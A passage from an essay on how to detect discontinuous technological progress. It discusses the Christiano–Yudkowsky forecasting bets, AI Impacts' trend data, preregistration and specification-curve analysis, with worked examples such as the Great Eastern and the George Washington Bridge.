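In this example, as more measures are searched, a smooth result loses its value as evidence sooner than a jump does. Even when a breakthrough occurs, each measure has a 40 percent chance of staying smooth, so at least one of eight will stay smooth 98 percent of the time. A gradualist who searches eight measures and presents one smooth line has therefore given almost no evidence against a breakthrough, though a jump found by the same search would be weak evidence for one.

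### Can gradualists name the smooth lines in advance?

Christiano answered that trends look mostly straight in foresight as well. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and suggested test scores, investment, company valuations and the size of improvements reported in research papers. He also argued that if, as Yudkowsky claimed, some measure always stays smooth but nobody can tell which one beforehand, then many plausible measures must be liable to jump. Yudkowsky should therefore expect more jumps than a gradualist on almost any list of measures, and the two could compare their predictions.

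Yudkowsky replied that his and Christiano's near-term predictions might hardly differ. He expects business as usual until a sudden end, so he also extrapolates straight lines while they last. Asked about a particular trend, he said it might continue or break. This position is consistent, but it makes it harder for him to claim credit for events such as AlphaGo, which he had said caught gradualists unprepared. Christiano objected that he couldn't take that credit when his view had made no different predictions beforehand.

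Christiano also had a reason to expect smooth progress on some measures and not others. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for the kind of usefulness people want from AI, so usefulness could leap between chimpanzees and humans while the traits under selection changed gradually. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects it to rise steadily. This reasoning resembles Grace's guess that progress is smoother on measures people care about, and it lets a forecaster choose the measure before seeing any data. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming smoothness by default. In his view, the human case shows that a small change in design can produce a very large gain in general ability, whatever the designer was aiming for.

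After discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a clear disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano settled on an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more by the end of that year. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that both companies announced gold-medal results after the 2025 contest, and that OpenAI claimed to have followed the same rules as the human contestants.

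Forecasters can score such a result in bits, where one bit means that the winner considered the outcome twice as likely as the loser did:

Yudkowsky's gain = log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit

If no AI had reached the standard, Christiano would have gained only log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about 0.13 bits. He had done a similar calculation for eight bets, with his probability at 4 percent and Yudkowsky's at 12 percent for each. If none of the eight events happened, the results would favour Christiano by a factor of 2. If one happened, they would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6, so a few bets of this kind can't settle much.

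The choice of measure mattered here too. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth. In 2025 both companies' systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, so they reached gold but missed this second milestone. Neither milestone directly tests whether progress was smooth, because AI could have reached gold by 2025 through fast but steady improvement. Christiano had said that the record of theorem proving was too short to extrapolate that far.

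### A list that was not chosen for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere classified 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had discontinuities, 12 of them big, and that another 13 might have had one. A critic answered that anyone who searches enough archives will find some variable on which progress was continuous. By that standard, the critic wrote, even the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic were continuous.

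Sempere replied that he hadn't been explaining jumps away. Radar, for example, improved over several versions during the Second World War, but he still classed it as a big discontinuity because progress was so fast. He added that if he had been too ready to call progress smooth, 12 out of 50 would be a lower bound.

The reply is partly fair, because Sempere used a standard that could give either answer, and it gave both. But he did not choose a measure for each technology in advance. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and used his judgement, so he was free to notice whichever aspect had changed most. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many, in which case 12 is not a lower bound.

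Someone from AI Impacts pointed out that the group had investigated eight of the same technologies. Sempere had marked seven of the eight as plausibly having big discontinuities, but AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three. Either he saw jumps that were not there or the group's measures missed some. Sempere suspects that the requirement for robustness excludes real jumps when the data are poor, such as the fall in European book prices after the printing press. When he assumed that only a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, his estimate of the share of technologies with a big jump fell from 24 to 8 percent.

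### Counting the measures that jump

If a researcher lists the measures before seeing the results, counting how many jump is much more informative than finding one that jumps or one that stays smooth. Under the table's assumptions, one jump among eight measures is strong evidence against a breakthrough, two leave the odds nearly even, and three favour a breakthrough by a factor of 23. So a breakthrough could be by far the better explanation even if five of the eight measures were smooth. Overlapping measures would count for less.

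Christiano suggested a test of this kind for future trends, in which the two sides pick ten quantities and count how many have a year with four times as much change as any earlier year. Suppose a gradualist gives each quantity a 2 percent chance per year of changing that much, and an opponent gives it 10 percent. Over five years, the gradualist would expect one such change in total and the opponent five. The chance of seeing at most one is about 74 percent if the gradualist is right and 3 percent if the opponent is right. Because the list is fixed in advance, the losing side couldn't change the result by adding another quantity afterwards.

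A single measure can also be informative if the researcher first states which consequence matters. For those defending a city against air attack in 1945, the relevant measure might be how many bombers had to get through to destroy it. The atomic bomb cut this number from many to one, a jump that a smooth trend in energy per dollar would not show. For an official planning the cost of an arsenal, energy per dollar would be the better measure.

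People can still disagree about what a smooth trend implies. Christiano's prediction about the world economy is clear enough to test, but Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption would limit AI's effects and keep economic output on trend until AI suddenly ended the world. On his view, we could learn almost nothing about the danger from smooth growth in output.

### Did the change outpace the people it affected?

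Sempere's critic proposed asking instead whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups, given how those groups make decisions. The critic described this decision-making as an OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. As an example, the critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs or of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The Aztecs encountered ships that European shipbuilders had developed over generations, without having seen the earlier versions.

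One way to make this precise is to call a change abrupt for a group if:

Time from the first clear sign to the effect < time the group needs to respond

This test is useful because it starts from a consequence and doesn't depend on finding the right curve. Sempere's radar example would probably pass it. Engineers improved radar step by step, but he notes that German submarines became much less effective once their opponents deployed it.

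However, a change can pass this test without departing from its trend. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold while a legislature spends two years on a law, so it would outpace the legislature without any discontinuity. A real jump in performance can also fail the test if it takes decades to affect anyone.

The test also leaves open what counts as the first clear sign. A laboratory prototype, for example, may be obvious to specialists but unknown to a government. Nor does the test settle whether to use the time a group needed to respond or the time it actually took. Yudkowsky described the Covid pandemic as a fairly smooth process that came in predictable waves, and complained that governments still did not hurry to build more vaccine factories. If the test uses the time actually taken, an indifferent government can make almost any change look abrupt.

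The choice of which group of people to consider may matter most. DeepMind's engineers watched AlphaGo improve for about two years. Professional Go players had about six weeks between the announcement that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion and its first game against Lee Sedol.

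## How could the measures be fixed before anyone looks?

Preregistration means fixing the measures, data rules and analysis in a dated document before seeing the results. A psychologist can do this because the experiment hasn't happened yet. A historian of explosives already knows about the atomic bomb, so a dated plan to study energy per kilogram might only record a choice made because of the bomb. In the earlier example, the historian chose the most dramatic graph half of the time because of a machine's reputation, which raised the risk of a false jump from 4 to 17 percent. The risk would still be 17 percent if the historian wrote the choice down first.

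However, historians rarely know everything beforehand. Whitney's cotton gin is famous, but hardly anyone knows how many pounds of cotton a foot gin cleaned in 1790. Before looking up such figures, historians can still plan how they will draw the trend or treat gaps in the records.

### Hiding what the analyst doesn't need to see

Epidemiologists who reuse old health surveys have a similar problem, since they may have analysed the same survey many times. Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, recommend that such researchers declare which data they have already seen. Ideally, an independent data manager would confirm this from a log. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* also argues that registering such work can be useful, and offers a template. Historians of technology would have to rely on their own declarations,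 because no log records what they have read about, for example, the Eiffel Tower.

A declaration reveals the bias, but removing it requires hiding information from the researchers. Baldwin and colleagues suggest giving researchers a dataset without the outcome, so that they can test their methods on the rest of the data. In a search for jumps, an assistant could tell the researchers which measures have data, for which years and from what sources, but withhold the values. AI Impacts chose measures partly by how easily it could find data, which researchers can judge without seeing a jump.

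The people who choose the measures could also work from a description such as "a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed", with no inventor or date, though many would still guess the inventor. A simpler safeguard is for the researchers to list eight measures and use one picked at random. The risk of a false jump then returns to 4 percent, as long as knowledge of the results didn't influence the list. Documents from before the breakthrough, such as advertisements and prize rules, could supply the list.

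Baldwin and colleagues also describe scrambling, which shuffles the data points to hide how the variables are related. This would fail for technological records. A record can only rise, so anyone could sort the shuffled values and recover the original graph.

Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, hiding the true values from themselves until they have settled how to analyze them. A researcher could do the same with records by removing the labels, multiplying every value in a series by the same secret number and shifting all its dates by the same number of years. These changes don't affect the size of a jump, measured in years, because the formula uses only relative gains and the time between data points.

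Such masking would be most useful for AI Impacts' judgements of robustness, which reduced 88 jumps to 20 and depended on one person. Two people could judge the masked graphs separately. If the assistant mixed in artificial series containing only noise, the share of these that the judges called robust would give an error rate, which the study lacks. Some graphs would still be easy to recognise. For example, a judge could probably identify the Eiffel Tower from a record that barely changes for thousands of years and then nearly doubles in five.

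### Holding some cases back

Researchers can also explore one part of their data freely and test what they find on the rest. Baldwin and colleagues mention using about 35 percent of a dataset for exploration. With AI Impacts' 38 trends, that would leave 25 for the test. If 8 of the 25 contained a large robust jump, the true share could plausibly lie between 17 and 52 percent. The range for the full set is 19 to 47 percent, so the loss of precision would be modest.

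The researchers would have to hold back whole areas for testing instead of single trends. If they explored one record of structure heights and tested their rules on another, the Pyramid of Djoser could appear in both. They would also need someone else to divide the areas. Fame would still be a problem, since the team picked all 38 trends partly because they seemed likely to jump.

Registering measures for technologies that don't exist yet prevents people from choosing measures to fit the results, because nobody knows the results yet. Christiano's offer to bet on named trends would have worked this way. But getting an answer takes years, and a list written today may omit the quantity that turns out to matter.

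### Describing the past or imitating a forecast

Researchers should also state in their plan what they mean by "the past trend". Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes between describing how a measure changed and asking how well a forecaster would have done at the time. In his example, when aircraft first crossed the Atlantic in 1919, it was unclear whether steamship crossing times were improving linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster in 1919 might have expected exponential progress and been wrong by far less.

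A description, unlike an imitation of a forecast, can therefore use information from after the breakthrough. This gives the researcher another choice to make after seeing the results.

Even when researchers use only data from before a jump, its measured size depends on how they draw the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* puts the George Washington Bridge 132 years ahead of its trend. The record span was 176 metres in 1826, 384 in 1869 and 564 in 1929, and the bridge raised it to 1,067 in 1931. A researcher could reasonably start the earlier trend in either 1826 or 1869, and fit either a straight line or an exponential.

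| Start of the trend | Jump on a straight line | Jump on an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 132 years | 54 years |
| 1869 | 166 years | 98 years |

The bridge counts as a large discontinuity against both straight-line trends but against neither exponential trend. AI Impacts warns that its list of which bridges count as jumps is not very robust to such choices. It marks five of the eight bridges in its table as more robust when the researchers tried other straight lines. Registering a rule in advance doesn't establish which trend is right, but it prevents the researcher from choosing one after seeing that 98 falls just short of 100.

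Imitating a forecast is difficult because researchers have to decide what the imaginary forecaster knew. Korzekwa doubts that anyone at the time had access to all the records of bridges and buildings that researchers can now collect from around the world. He also thinks it plausible that nobody knew the state of both the American and German nuclear programmes when the first nuclear weapon was tested in 1945.

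A sensible forecaster would not always extend a trend line. The 1866 transatlantic cable improved on the 1858 cable nearly as much as the 1858 cable had improved on ships. But the 1858 cable worked extremely badly, and the 1866 cable performed about as well as other good cables of its time. Korzekwa thinks a forecaster would have asked how soon someone would pay for another expedition and get a normal cable working.

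AI Impacts mostly chose description. Korzekwa gives several reasons, including that other people can reuse the results and that nobody has to guess what a forecaster would have thought. A registered plan could combine much of both approaches by using a fixed rule to draw a trend from earlier data alone, then describing each point relative to that trend. AI Impacts came close to this, since its researchers generally reassessed the trend at each data point, but they used judgement rather than a fixed rule.

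### A list of measures made for another purpose

A historian could take the measures from a list that someone else has already compiled. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) built their list from what a technology does and what limits it. They had applied the method to information technology in 2006 and then extended it to energy. For both, they considered three functions: storage, transportation and transformation (an engine, for example, turns heat into motion). Each measure is the useful output divided by a constraint, such as mass, volume or cost.

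For stored energy, this gives three measures. The table shows each measure's yearly progress, with a 95 percent confidence interval, and the one-year gain that would count as a ten-year jump.

| Measure of stored energy | Period | Yearly progress | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-hours per kilogram | 1884–2005 | 2.8% ± 0.4 | 35% |
| Watt-hours per litre | 1884–2004 | 3.7% ± 0.4 | 49% |
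| Watt-hours per dollar | 1950–2005 | 3.1% ± 1.3 | 40% |

The constraint affects which battery sets the record. Lithium batteries overtook lead-acid ones per kilogram and per litre, but in the data up to 2005 no other battery beat lead-acid per dollar. Lithium batteries therefore could not have been a jump on that measure before 2005.

The list also doesn't settle which technologies to include. Koh and Magee leave out explosives, partly because it is hard to get useful work from them, and they don't compare batteries with stored fuel, which they call clearly superior. These exclusions determine the record, since the best battery in their data stores 190 watt-hours per kilogram, while TNT stores about 1,280 (4.6 megajoules per kilogram). They also exclude nuclear reactions from their measures of transformation, so their study could not have found the jump of 1945.

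Another choice is whether to follow energy storage as a whole or each kind of device. The energy stored per kilogram rose by 2.8 percent a year for batteries, 11.1 percent for flywheels and 14.8 percent for capacitors, which store electric charge. A device that doubled this measure in one year would be 24 years ahead of the battery trend but only 4 years ahead of the capacitor trend.

Batteries also have qualities that none of the three measures covers, such as how long they take to charge. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2020) proposes a way to combine several qualities into a price for the service that a cell provides:

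Price per service = price per cell ÷ (energy capacity^h₁ × energy density^h₂)

The exponents h₁ and h₂ set how much each quality counts. If a new cell doubles the energy density at the same price and capacity, the price per service halves when h₂ is 1, falls by 29 percent when h₂ is 0.5, and stays the same when h₂ is 0. Anyone who sets the exponents after seeing the new cell can therefore make the measured jump larger or smaller.

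*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) defines "intensive" performance as an output divided by a resource. If AI Impacts had required every measure to take this form, it would have excluded heights of structures and sizes of ships, which account for 42 of its 88 substantial jumps. Speeds would have qualified, since they divide distance by time.

The rule doesn't remove the effect of size, though. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, while its cost grows mainly with its surface area. Doubling every dimension gives eight times the capacity for about four times the cost, which roughly doubles the capacity per dollar. Someone could therefore make this measure jump by paying for an enormous furnace, without improving the design.

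Koh and Magee report continuous exponential progress and no clear discontinuities, even where one technology replaced another. But they set no threshold in years. They allow that the arrival of electrical power transmission may have been "perhaps a modest capability discontinuity". By their estimate, electricity in 1890 could already carry perhaps a hundred times as much power over distance as mechanical methods, such as belts and ropes, whose performance grew by only 0.7 percent a year. AI Impacts' formula would turn this into roughly 660 years of progress:

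ln(100) ÷ 0.007 ≈ 660

The figure is very uncertain because the growth rate comes from sparse and mostly recent data. At 1.2 percent, the top of the confidence interval, the jump would still be about 380 years. So two research groups could agree on the measure and the data and still disagree about whether there was a large jump.

The choice of a list of measures can also favour one answer. Koh and Magee wanted broad measures with stable trends that would remain useful when one device replaced another. This is sensible for comparing technologies over a century, but a researcher who used their list to study how often progress jumps would start with measures that may be smoother than most.

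*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) describes a longer list, collected by Magee and others, of 71 measures in 28 areas of technology. It notes that the yearly rates of improvement are similar for different constraints, but measures with similar average rates may not jump together. Over a decade, one measure can double steadily while another doubles in a single year and stays flat for the rest, and both will have the same average rate.

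### A model protocol for batteries

The main advantage of Koh and Magee's list is its date. They published it in 2008 with data up to 2005, so they could not have chosen its measures to suit later batteries. A researcher could use it to study the twenty years from 2006 to 2025. The plan might look like this:

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The researchers know that lithium batteries became much cheaper and more common. They have not seen yearly figures for the period. |
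| Measures | Energy per dollar is the main measure. Energy per kilogram and per litre are secondary. Each follows the best rechargeable cell on general sale, with prices in 2005 dollars. |
| Data sources | Two people search separately for five days each, first in government reports, then in journals, then in price lists. They settle disagreements before anyone draws a graph. |
| Trend rule | Each measure continues exponentially at its rate up to 2005. Only steps between consecutive years can count as jumps. |
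| Threshold | A jump is at least ten years ahead of the trend. It is robust if it also passes at the top of the confidence interval for the past rate. |
| Noise model | Yearly changes have heavy tails and the typical noise for a technology improving at that rate. |
| Related measures | Jumps by the same cell on several measures count as one event. |
| Sentence to report | "Energy per dollar made [number] ten-year jumps between 2006 and 2025; energy per kilogram made [number] and energy per litre [number]." |

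The units matter because Koh and Magee use "specific energy" for energy per litre and "density" for energy per kilogram, the reverse of common usage. The search also needs a limit. AI Impacts points out that a measure is not fully specified until it includes how the researcher will get the information, and suggests adding words such as "findable by us within one day of searching online".

The robustness rule replaces personal judgement with a calculation. For energy per dollar, the top of the confidence interval is 4.4 percent a year, so a robust jump would need a gain of 61 percent in one year instead of 40 percent.

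The limit on gaps in the records can change the result. Suppose energy per dollar rose by a steady 15 percent a year after 2005. Each year would bring about 4.6 years of progress at the old rate, or a lead of 3.6 years after subtracting the year that passed, which is too small to count as a jump. If the records had a three-year gap, the step across it would equal 13.7 years of progress, a lead of 10.7 years, and would count as a substantial jump only because data were missing. The researchers should also report the total gain, since fast but steady progress would otherwise go unnoticed.

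Testing three measures every year for twenty years makes 60 tests. The chance of at least one false jump is about 3 percent, assuming independent measures, known past rates, the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier and the noise on Farmer and Lafond's line. The ten-year threshold is therefore strict enough here. However, Farmer and Lafond studied costs, so their line is less certain for energy per kilogram or per litre.

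The plan's choice of batteries still depends on hindsight, because batteries are interesting partly because people know that they improved. To avoid this, the researcher could use all 14 measures that Koh and Magee studied for energy and information. If each set a new record every year, there would be 280 new data points. At AI Impacts' average rate of 1.4 percent, about four of them would be large robust jumps. Finding none would suggest that the rate is too high for measures of this kind.

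### Does registration change what researchers find?

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

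Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. This closely resembles the problem of technological jumps, because the same treatment can succeed on one measure and not on another, and registration fixes in advance which measure counts.

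The comparison isn't an experiment, and anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed to the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, at 60 percent before and 64 percent after, so tougher comparison treatments probably don't explain it. They also considered the possibility that fewer effective drugs were in development.

The kind of outcome changed too. In 16 of the 30 earlier trials, the main outcome was an intermediate one, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. Only 4 of the later trials used an intermediate outcome, and most counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But among the trials that didn't use intermediate outcomes, successes still fell from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. Sorting the outcomes takes some judgement, but the change in outcomes clearly doesn't explain the whole drop.

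Some journals go further and offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the results. Baldwin and colleagues cite evidence that registered work reports more null results, including Scheel, Schijen and Lakens's 2021 comparison with ordinary psychology papers. They also cite studies that found smaller effects and more successful replications in registered work. These differences could partly reflect which researchers choose to register and which hypotheses they test.

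Choosing measures in advance has little effect if researchers don't follow the plan. Baldwin and colleagues describe a project that checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, the published papers reported 58 percent of the planned outcomes and added 5.3 new ones without disclosing that they were unplanned. At that rate, a study that registered eight measures of a cotton gin would report about five of them and add about five unplanned ones. In a different sample of 323 trials, 45 were registered only after they had finished.

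Psychologists have had similar trouble. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first papers to earn a badge for preregistration in the journal *Psychological Science*. The researchers found 38 plans but could check only 27. They couldn't clearly identify the final version of four, and another seven lacked basic details. Two of the 27 studies followed their plan completely, and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose.

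Many of these deviations may have been harmless. One team disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of 80 because it recruited one by mistake. Others matter more, such as the undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis in 13 of the 27 studies and to the rules for excluding data in 12. In a search for jumps, an exclusion rule can determine whether a doubtful early machine counts as a predecessor.

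*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, or 28 percent of its small sample, either followed their plan or disclosed every deviation. The rate was 11 percent in Claesen and colleagues' study, which also had a small sample. A study of technological jumps should therefore end with a list of every registered measure and its result, including measures for which the researchers found no data, so that readers can easily compare the study with its plan.

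### Poor measures and missed discoveries

Registering a poor measure doesn't make it a good one. Someone could register the number of live fish in Times Square, AI Impacts' example of a measure far from anything people care about, and follow the plan perfectly. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues question whether preregistration is worthwhile at all. According to Baldwin and colleagues, Szollosi's group shares Rubin's view that a hypothesis can come after the results if it follows from existing theory or evidence.

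But a good reason for choosing a measure doesn't show how many others the researcher tried. Registration addresses that problem. Judging whether a measure is good still takes theory and expert knowledge, but registration can help there too if reviewers see the reasons for the measure before anyone knows which result it gives.

A strict plan can also commit researchers to a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for sound statistics, and that departing from a flawed plan can improve a study. A team that had registered an exponential trend for Royal Navy warships would have found jumps that disappear when measured against a hyperbolic one. Baldwin and colleagues suggest registering a decision tree, which states in advance what the researchers will do if an assumption fails. The naval team could have registered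 a test for faster-than-exponential growth, using only data from before each ship. If an unforeseen problem arises, the team can report both the planned and the corrected results.

Preregistration allows researchers to explore beyond their plan, provided that they say which analyses they added later. Some still worry that plans discourage discovery. AI Impacts found many of its jumps where it wasn't looking, and its study of penicillin moved on to new measures as the researchers learned more about the disease. Testing an unexpected jump is harder, because a historian can't rerun the past to see whether it happens again. Sometimes a parallel case can take the place of new data. For example, a researcher who first notices a jump in travel speed across the Atlantic could register the same measure for the Pacific before looking up any crossings there.

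## What does it show to run every reasonable analysis at once?

A registered plan stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its result, but it still leaves readers with only one analysis. For example, the George Washington Bridge's lead over its trend ranged from 54 to 166 years across four reasonable specifications, and readers of a study with a registered plan would have seen only one of those figures. Researchers can instead calculate all of them and publish every result.

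Psychologists have two closely related methods for running every reasonable analysis at once, multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis. According to FORRT's *Multiverse analysis*, the two methods differ in how they display the results. A multiverse analysis uses a histogram and a grid, while a specification curve sorts the results by size.

### How one dataset becomes 120

Steegen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that researchers partly construct their data by deciding whom to exclude, how to combine answers and where to draw the line between groups. Each combination of decisions gives a slightly different dataset.

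Their example is a 2013 study by Durante and others, who reported that single women were less religious on fertile days of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. In the first sample, of 275 women, this difference had a p-value of 0.012. Steegen and colleagues listed five decisions behind the result, such as which days count as fertile and which women count as single. For the fertile days alone they found five definitions in papers by Durante and her collaborators. The options multiply:

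5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations

Sixty of these were inconsistent because they estimated the length of a woman's cycle one way and excluded women based on a different estimate. The researchers ran the original test on the remaining 120 datasets, and 7 gave a significant result.

In the second sample, of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations were significant. The grid was more useful than this count because it showed which decisions mattered. One answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. When the researchers counted these women as being in relationships, the effect on religiosity mostly disappeared. Registering one of the 210 combinations beforehand would have hidden how much the result depended on this choice. A clearer question would have removed the choice and reduced the 210 combinations to 70. Steegen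 and colleagues call this "deflating" the multiverse, and they think researchers should do it by improving their measurements and theories.

### Testing a whole curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, went further and tested all the results together in *Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper published in revised form in 2020. They call a specification reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not merely repeat another. For example, adding 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm is practically the same as adding 1.1, so only one of the two belongs in the set.

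They tried the method on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Researchers testing the claim had to decide which storms to leave out, how to measure femininity, what kind of regression to run, what to control for and where to look for the effect. Combining these options produced 1,728 reasonable specifications. Sorted by size, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more for a feminine name. A column of dots beneath each estimate showed the choices behind it.

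Only 37 of the 1,728 results were significant, but 1,704 pointed in the predicted direction. To test whether chance alone could produce this much agreement, the researchers shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times. A shuffled name cannot have affected how many people died, so these datasets contain no effect of names. The researchers ran all 1,728 specifications on each dataset and compared the results with the real ones.

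| Summary of the curve | Real hurricanes | Share of shuffled datasets at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect of a feminine name | 1.63 more deaths | 46% |
| Results in the predicted direction | 1,704 of 1,728 | 16% |
| Significant results in the predicted direction | 37 of 1,728 | 85% |

In about one in six shuffled datasets, the estimates leaned at least as heavily in one direction as they did in the real data. The 1,728 analyses all use nearly the same storms, so if chance raises one estimate, it raises most of the others too. Their near-unanimous agreement was therefore weak evidence.

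A specification curve can also support a finding. The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which employers received fictitious job applications. All 90 specifications showed fewer replies to applicants with distinctively Black names, 85 of them significantly. Almost no shuffled dataset produced as many significant results.

### The *Great Eastern* in four cells

The same approach works for technological jumps, except that each analysis produces a number of years instead of an estimated effect. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is a good small example because AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* gives how many years ahead of the trend it was for two measures and two trend shapes. The measures are tonnage, an old estimate of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width, and displacement, which is the ship's weight.

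| Measure | Exponential trend | Hyperbolic trend |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | 416 years | 11 years |
| Displacement | 407 years | 13 years |

The choice of measure makes almost no difference. The choice of trend shape changes the result by a factor of more than thirty.

AI Impacts had no long series for the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the trend for Royal Navy warships instead. It argues that this is safe because the record for all ships can never have been lower than the Navy's, and the two were close shortly before 1858. If civilian ships had been larger in earlier times, the overall record must have risen more slowly than the Navy's, which would put the *Great Eastern* even further ahead of the trend.

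On a hyperbolic trend, the yearly percentage growth itself keeps rising. AI Impacts noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in a roughly straight line, which gives this formula:

Tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constant c is negative, so the denominator shrinks every year. It reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts an infinitely large ship. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, could therefore be at most about 11 years ahead of the trend, even if it had weighed a million tons. Near 1869, we can't use the hyperbolic trend to distinguish a large jump from a moderate one.

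The hyperbola is hard to exclude as unreasonable despite this, because it fits the earlier data surprisingly well. AI Impacts knows of no reason why ships should have grown in this way. But suppose an analyst in 1804 had drawn each kind of trend through the record tonnages of 1701 and 1804 and extended it to 1852. The straight line would have predicted 2,832 tons, the exponential 2,903 and the hyperbola 3,640. The largest warship of 1852, the *Duke of Wellington*, measured 3,759. The comparison slightly favors the hyperbola, since AI Impacts chose the cube after seeing the whole series.

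### Adding the time window

Four possible starting dates and three trend shapes turn the four cells into twelve for tonnage alone. The table includes only the warships that AI Impacts lists as jumps, so its figures differ somewhat from AI Impacts' own, which use the full dataset.

| Start of the trend | Straight line | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | 1,542 years | 390 years | 16 years |
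| 1756 | 1,072 | 280 | 12 |
| 1804 | 745 | 214 | 15 |
| 1839 | 376 | 117 | 11 |

All twelve specifications put the ship at least ten years ahead of the trend, and eight put it at least a hundred years ahead. Whether the jump counts as large depends entirely on the trend's shape. The starting date changes the straight-line figure fourfold but never moves a result across either threshold.

For land speed records, by contrast, whether there is a jump at all depends on the window used for the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no substantial jump relative to a single straight-line trend, but finds jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years relative to several shorter ones, all made by cars with jet engines.

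The shorter lines have very different slopes. Just before the second jet car of 1964, the record had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour per year. At that rate, a car that beats a year-old record by 20 miles an hour is ten years ahead of the trend. Over the following stretch, to 1965, the record rose by 164 miles an hour per year. A ten-year jump against that trend would require a gain of about 1,800 miles an hour in one year, and nobody has driven that fast. So the same car could count as a ten-year jump or fall below the trend, depending on when the researcher thinks the new trend began.

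The threshold matters here too. Three of the four jumps are only just over ten years, so a threshold of 15 years would leave one. The result also depends on which vehicles count. The first jet car to beat the record, in September 1963, did so unofficially, partly because its engine did not drive its wheels. The governing bodies agreed to recognise such cars in December 1964. A researcher who followed only wheel-driven cars would have a sensible series with none of the four jumps.

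Nuño Sempere met a similar problem with journeys around the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he estimates that the first trip by plane, in 1931, was either 11 or 40.5 years ahead of the trend. One of his curves fits the first cosmonaut's orbit to within a year but, as with the infinitely large ship, eventually predicts something impossible, in this case journeys that take negative time. A straight-line extrapolation instead gives about four jumps in the series.

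### What a full curve would contain

A fuller study of one measure might use three trend shapes, four windows, two data sources, and either the record or the typical value at each date. That makes 48 specifications, minus any that contradict themselves. Testing several thresholds doesn't have to add more. If the researcher plots the size of each jump in years, with lines at 10 and 100, readers can see how many specifications pass each threshold and can also apply their own.

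Different sources can also define a jump differently. For the length of the *Great Eastern*, Sempere gives a discontinuity of about 40 years, roughly a tenth of the exponential figures for tonnage and displacement. Sempere seems to have measured how long other ships took to catch up, since AI Impacts reports that they took 41 years to exceed the *Great Eastern*'s length. The ship's smaller gain in length does not explain the difference. At 211 metres, it was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and doubling every dimension of a ship makes it eight times as heavy, but length also grows more slowly than weight along the earlier trend.

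By the same method, the ship was 43 years ahead in gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and 55 years ahead in passenger capacity. This method needs no trend line, but the lead grows if nobody wants to compete, and the *Great Eastern* lost so much money that few owners would have wanted another. A full curve could include the catch-up time, but in a separate group, since it describes what happened after the launch.

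The final test is the hardest part to adapt. Shuffling works for hurricanes because a storm could have received any name, but inventions don't arrive in random years. Shuffling a technology's yearly gains would only move the jump to another date, so every shuffled history would contain an equally large gain and the real jump would not look unusual.

Researchers therefore need a model of smooth progress, estimated from data before the breakthrough. The random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond fitted to costs is one candidate. A researcher could use it to generate 500 artificial histories with the same gaps as the real records, keep only the values that set a record, and run all 48 specifications on each history. If 10 of the 500 histories had a median jump at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be 0.02.

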